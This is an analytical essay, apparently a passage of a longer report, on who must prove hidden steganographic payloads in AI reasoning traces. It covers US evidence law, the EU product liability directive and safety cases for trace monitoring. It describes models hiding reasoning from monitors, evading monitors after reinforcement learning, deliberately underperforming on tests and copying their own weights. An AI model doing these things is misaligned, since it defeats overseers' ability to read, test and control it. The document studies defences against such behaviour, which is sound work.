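Courts jail people to make them reveal a key, but how long someone stays silent in jail is also some evidence about whether they have one. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a man knows his password, and that 80% of people who know it would give in within 18 months. If he is still silent by then, the probability that he knows it falls to 64%, because nobody who has forgotten the password can give in. But a man who expects a long sentence if the police open his drives has a strong reason to hold out. If only 20% of such people would give in, 18 months of silence lowers the probability only to 88%, so the judge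 learns almost nothing from it.

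## Who must prove it when a developer holds the evidence

An American AI company could not resist a demand for its records the way John Doe resisted the order to decrypt his drives, because companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell ran his business at first under his own name and later through two companies. His wife and mother were directors but had no authority over the business. When a grand jury demanded the companies' books, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally.

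The justices ruled against Braswell five to four. If he had still been trading under his own name, he could have tried to show that producing the records amounted to testifying against himself. But he held them as the companies' agent, and the companies had no privilege against self-incrimination for him to claim. Prosecutors still could not use the fact that he personally had produced the records as evidence against him. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) quotes a trial judge who applied the same rule to limited liability companies, so a developer could not avoid it by choosing that legal form.

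A grand jury could therefore demand a developer's stored traces and training records, and probably its weights. Interpreting the weights would be harder than obtaining them. They contain whatever the model uses to decode its own traces, but the developer's engineers may be no better than the auditor at finding it. Schulz notes that researchers still have only incomplete methods for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A judge can jail someone for withholding a password, but can't force engineers to reveal a decoding key they are unable to find in the weights. Their failure to produce one isn't evidence of a payload either, since they would be equally unable to explain the weights of a model that hid nothing.

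### When the traces are missing

In civil cases, a court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits when US federal judges may do this for electronic evidence.

Suppose a user sues over harm that an AI agent caused, and the developer has deleted the agent's traces. Under the rule set out in the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), the court can impose a sanction only if it finds that the developer should have preserved the traces because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the traces can't be restored or replaced. If the loss has harmed the user's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair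 that harm. To presume that the traces were unfavourable to the developer, or to decide the whole case against it, the judge must also find that it intended to deprive the user of them.

*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that five federal appeals courts had accepted that negligence could be enough in at least some circumstances before the rule took effect in December 2015. The committee that wrote the rule rejected this, explaining in its note that carelessly lost information could have favoured either side. The note appears in *Rule 37*, a page from EDRM, a group that publishes guidance on electronic evidence.

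The committee's reasoning also makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. If a server deletes every trace after 30 days, damaging and harmless traces are equally likely to be deleted, so deletion has a likelihood ratio of one. Suppose 40% of developers with damaging traces would destroy them on purpose, compared with 2% of developers with harmless ones. Deliberate destruction then has a likelihood ratio of 20.

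That ratio applies to damaging traces in general, which might contain plain English discussion of the harm. We can infer little from it about payloads, because a developer that could not read a payload would have had no reason to destroy it.

The condition that nobody can replace the evidence raises an unusual question for AI, because a court would have to decide whether a similar trace was an adequate replacement. A developer that kept the weights, prompts and random seeds could run the model again, but small rounding differences would probably make a long trace diverge from the original. The new trace might not be adequate if the user was looking for a code in the exact wording.

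Courts enforce these conditions. According to the legal-commentary site Mondaq, the judge in *Hubbard v. Crow*, a dispute over an unedited podcast recording, refused sanctions because the party seeking them had not shown that the recording was irreplaceable. *Unintentional Consequences?*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a case against the drug company Actelion in which a federal judge in Maryland found the evidence of intent insufficient.

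Rule 37(e) covers only lost information. If a developer still has its traces and defies an order to produce them, the judge can treat disputed facts as established for the case without first finding an intent to deprive. In principle, those facts could include that a trace held a payload. That would settle the point in the lawsuit, but an auditor should not count it as a confirmed case of steganography.

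### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) eases the burden of proof on people injured by a product and holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update could make one count as a new product.

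Software is a product under the directive. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems that people use over the internet, but not "information", such as the content of an e-book. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information, but that argument would be harder to make about an agent that acts on a user's computer.

Suppose such an agent deletes a woman's family photographs while its trace describes a routine removal of duplicates. To get evidence from the developer under Article 9, she has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, the developer may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying existing evidence, which could include a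 list of every trace in which the agent deleted files. It is less clear that the developer would have to run a new experiment, such as retraining a copy of the model on paraphrased traces.

Article 10 still requires her to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But it tells the court to presume some of these facts in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
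|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

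Unlike Rule 37(e), the presumption for failing to disclose does not require intent. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that had already deleted its traces might escape the presumption. The developer's position would be weaker if the law required the product to keep logs and the product did not, because the preamble treats that failure as a breach of a safety rule.

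The presumption for excessively difficult cases seems to fit AI best. The woman would not have to explain how the model works, or even how its workings make her case harder to prove. She would still have to show that a defect was likely. A flag from a test like the one in the earlier example, which raised the probability of a payload from 0.1% to 9%, would be far from enough.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that she told the agent to delete the folder. Under Article 11, it can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defect in this case is that the agent deletes files it shouldn't, so the defence fails if ordinary testing would have revealed that, even if the model used a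 perfect code that nobody could have found.

For the same reason, she may be able to win without mentioning steganography. An agent that destroys photographs while removing duplicates has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, whatever its trace contains. The directive is therefore most useful where hidden reasoning leads to visible harm, but it leaves out some important kinds of harm. Only people can claim, so a company could not claim if an AI agent attacked its servers. Discrimination alone does not trigger liability, so the directive would also exclude applicants whom Anwar and colleagues' loan model rejected because of their nationality.

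### Safety cases

Liability rules compensate people after something has gone wrong, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue in advance that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the system lacks the ability to cause one, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not cause one even if it could, or that another AI system that people trust has judged it safe.

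Schulz combines an argument from inability with an argument from safeguards in his 2025 roadmap for safety cases based on reading traces. For example, to address the danger that a model copies its own weights to an outside server, the developer first argues that the model could not work out how to do this without writing down intermediate steps. The developer then argues that if the model did write down the steps, a monitor would catch it.

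The traces don't have to be a truthful record of everything the model computes. It can write irrelevant text or solve harmless problems internally, as long as it can't get through the dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing. To support such a case, the developer would have to do the following:

1. Confirm that the model still reasons in text. Some experimental models feed their internal activations back into themselves instead, which researchers call neuralese.
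2. Measure its dangerous abilities without a trace. The result will be too high if the model can reason in its answer, and too low if the test denies it filler tokens or the model underperforms on purpose.
3. Test whether it can hide dangerous reasoning from the monitor, giving it increasing help. This includes an explanation of the monitor, suggested codes, private space to plan, automated searches for better strategies and finally reinforcement learning against the monitor.
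4. If it can hide its reasoning, abandon the safety case, retrain the model under less pressure to encode, or find a reliable way to translate the trace.

Schulz, who uses "encoded reasoning" in the broad sense described earlier, divides it into forms that he believes cover every possibility and suggests what kind of training might produce each:

| Form | What a reader would see | What might produce it |
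|---|---|---|
| Linguistic drift | An unfamiliar dialect | Long training without a reward for readability, or penalties for long traces |
| Steganography | Ordinary text about something else | Penalties for text that looks suspicious or incomprehensible |
| Alien reasoning | Familiar words in an argument people can't follow | Rewards for performance beyond what human methods can achieve |

A developer that penalises strange words to stop linguistic drift can encourage the model to hide its reasoning in ordinary words instead. Schulz also warns that the common practice of keeping a model's writing close to its earlier style could have this effect, because it discourages new words but not new meanings for existing ones.

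The hardest question is how much help to give the model in step 3. Schulz argues that a developer relying on safeguards in wide deployment must try every kind of help a prompt can provide, because the model may encounter research papers describing codes. Reinforcement learning is different, because earlier research found that enough of it let models evade a monitor completely. The developer would have to show that the model's actual training put less pressure on it than the training in that research did, and nobody has a rigorous way to compare the two levels of pressure. A model might also fail the tests deliberately, or avoid trying the behaviour that reinforcement learning would reward.

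The argument from incapacity has become harder to make since Schulz published the roadmap. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. As models do more internally, they can do more dangerous things without producing a trace for the monitor to read.

### Arguments about the burden

One argument for placing the burden on developers is that they can investigate most easily. A developer knows which words it penalised in training, can rerun the model as often as it likes, and can train a second copy without the penalties, but Apollo Research could see Astra's traces for only two days. European lawmakers similarly justified helping claimants on the grounds that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure.

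Incentives also favor putting the burden of proof on the developer. A developer benefits from keeping fewer records and running fewer tests if the auditor must prove that a payload exists. When the developer must prove that its system is safe, it has a reason to keep its models' reasoning readable, because every gap in its evidence counts against it.

However, if developers have the burden of proof, an innocent developer may be unable to clear itself, like the owner of an encrypted drive who can't prove the drive has no hidden volume. Payloads are probably rare, so most developers who failed to prove their traces were clean would have clean traces. Small companies would find the tests especially expensive. Developers would also design the tests and could choose ones their models are likely to pass.

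The European Parliament debated AI liability in October 2026, after the European Commission had proposed separate liability rules in 2022 and withdrawn them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members wanted a new law making AI companies liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act, although parts of that act were not yet in force. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents had drawn attention to harm during testing, before a system reaches the market.

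Even if developers should carry the burden of proof, how much they must prove should depend on what happens if they fail. Suppose a payload would make a model dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Delay is then better whenever the probability of a payload exceeds one in 51, or about 2%. A flag that raised the probability to 9% would justify a delay, but not an accusation of concealment.

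An intermediate arrangement would resemble the British rule on lost encryption keys. The auditor would only have to meet an evidential burden, for example by showing that a model gains much more from its traces than a comparable reader does. The developer would then have to explain the difference or show that it was harmless. Developers would not have to answer every suspicion, but the arrangement would work only if auditors had enough access to find the difference.

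### Limiting what a hidden message could do

A developer making a safety case needs to show only that any hidden message would be too short, or of too little use, to make the model dangerous. This standard avoids the main objection to putting the burden on developers, which is that nobody can prove the absence of a perfectly hidden message. That objection is correct for an auditor who has only the text, but a safety case doesn't require proof that no message exists.

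The simplest test is to let the model keep its trace, including any code it may contain, and give it the dangerous task. If it fails all 300 independent attempts, its true success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, even with the help of anything hidden in its traces. This test requires no knowledge of the code, but it works only if the model uses its full ability and still cannot do the task.

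For a more capable model, the developer could restrict how much information passes from one stage of reasoning to the next. Schulz discusses splitting a problem among separate copies of a model, each of which sees only what it needs for its part. Suppose a restriction of this kind guarantees that the hidden part of everything passed on can take at most 2^k different values, or k bits. Then, with everything else equal:

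chance of success with the message ≤ 2^k × chance of success without it

A hidden message of k bits can multiply a model's chance of success by at most 2^k, because a model without the message could guess it at random and be right at least once in 2^k attempts on average. If the model would succeed once in 100,000 attempts without a message, ten hidden bits could raise its chance to about 1% at most.

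This guarantee holds even for a perfect code, but it weakens quickly as more bits get through. At 17 bits, the formula gives more than 100% and so limits nothing. Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser let through about 3 bits per kilobyte, which would reach 17 bits in less than six kilobytes of text. That figure is only an average, whereas the formula needs a limit that no code can exceed. The developer would also need about 300,000 consecutive failures to show that a model succeeds without a message at most once in 100,000 attempts.

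Long traces will usually have room for far more than 17 bits, so the developer would also have to measure how useful any hidden content is. It could compare the model's performance on the dangerous task when using its original traces and when using versions rewritten by a trusted model. A small difference would be reassuring only if the rewriting destroyed any hidden code, and some of the conventions that Anwar and colleagues planted survived even aggressive paraphrasing. They also proved that no finite list of tasks can rule out every payload.

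The reply to the objection therefore works for specific dangers, such as a model copying its weights to another server, but a developer can't use it to show that its model's traces hide nothing. It would be reasonable to require developers to state a limit for each serious danger before release, with an error rate and enough access for outsiders to check it. A developer that couldn't provide this might have to restrict what the model is allowed to do. Anyone who accused the model of hiding a message in a particular trace would still have to prove it.
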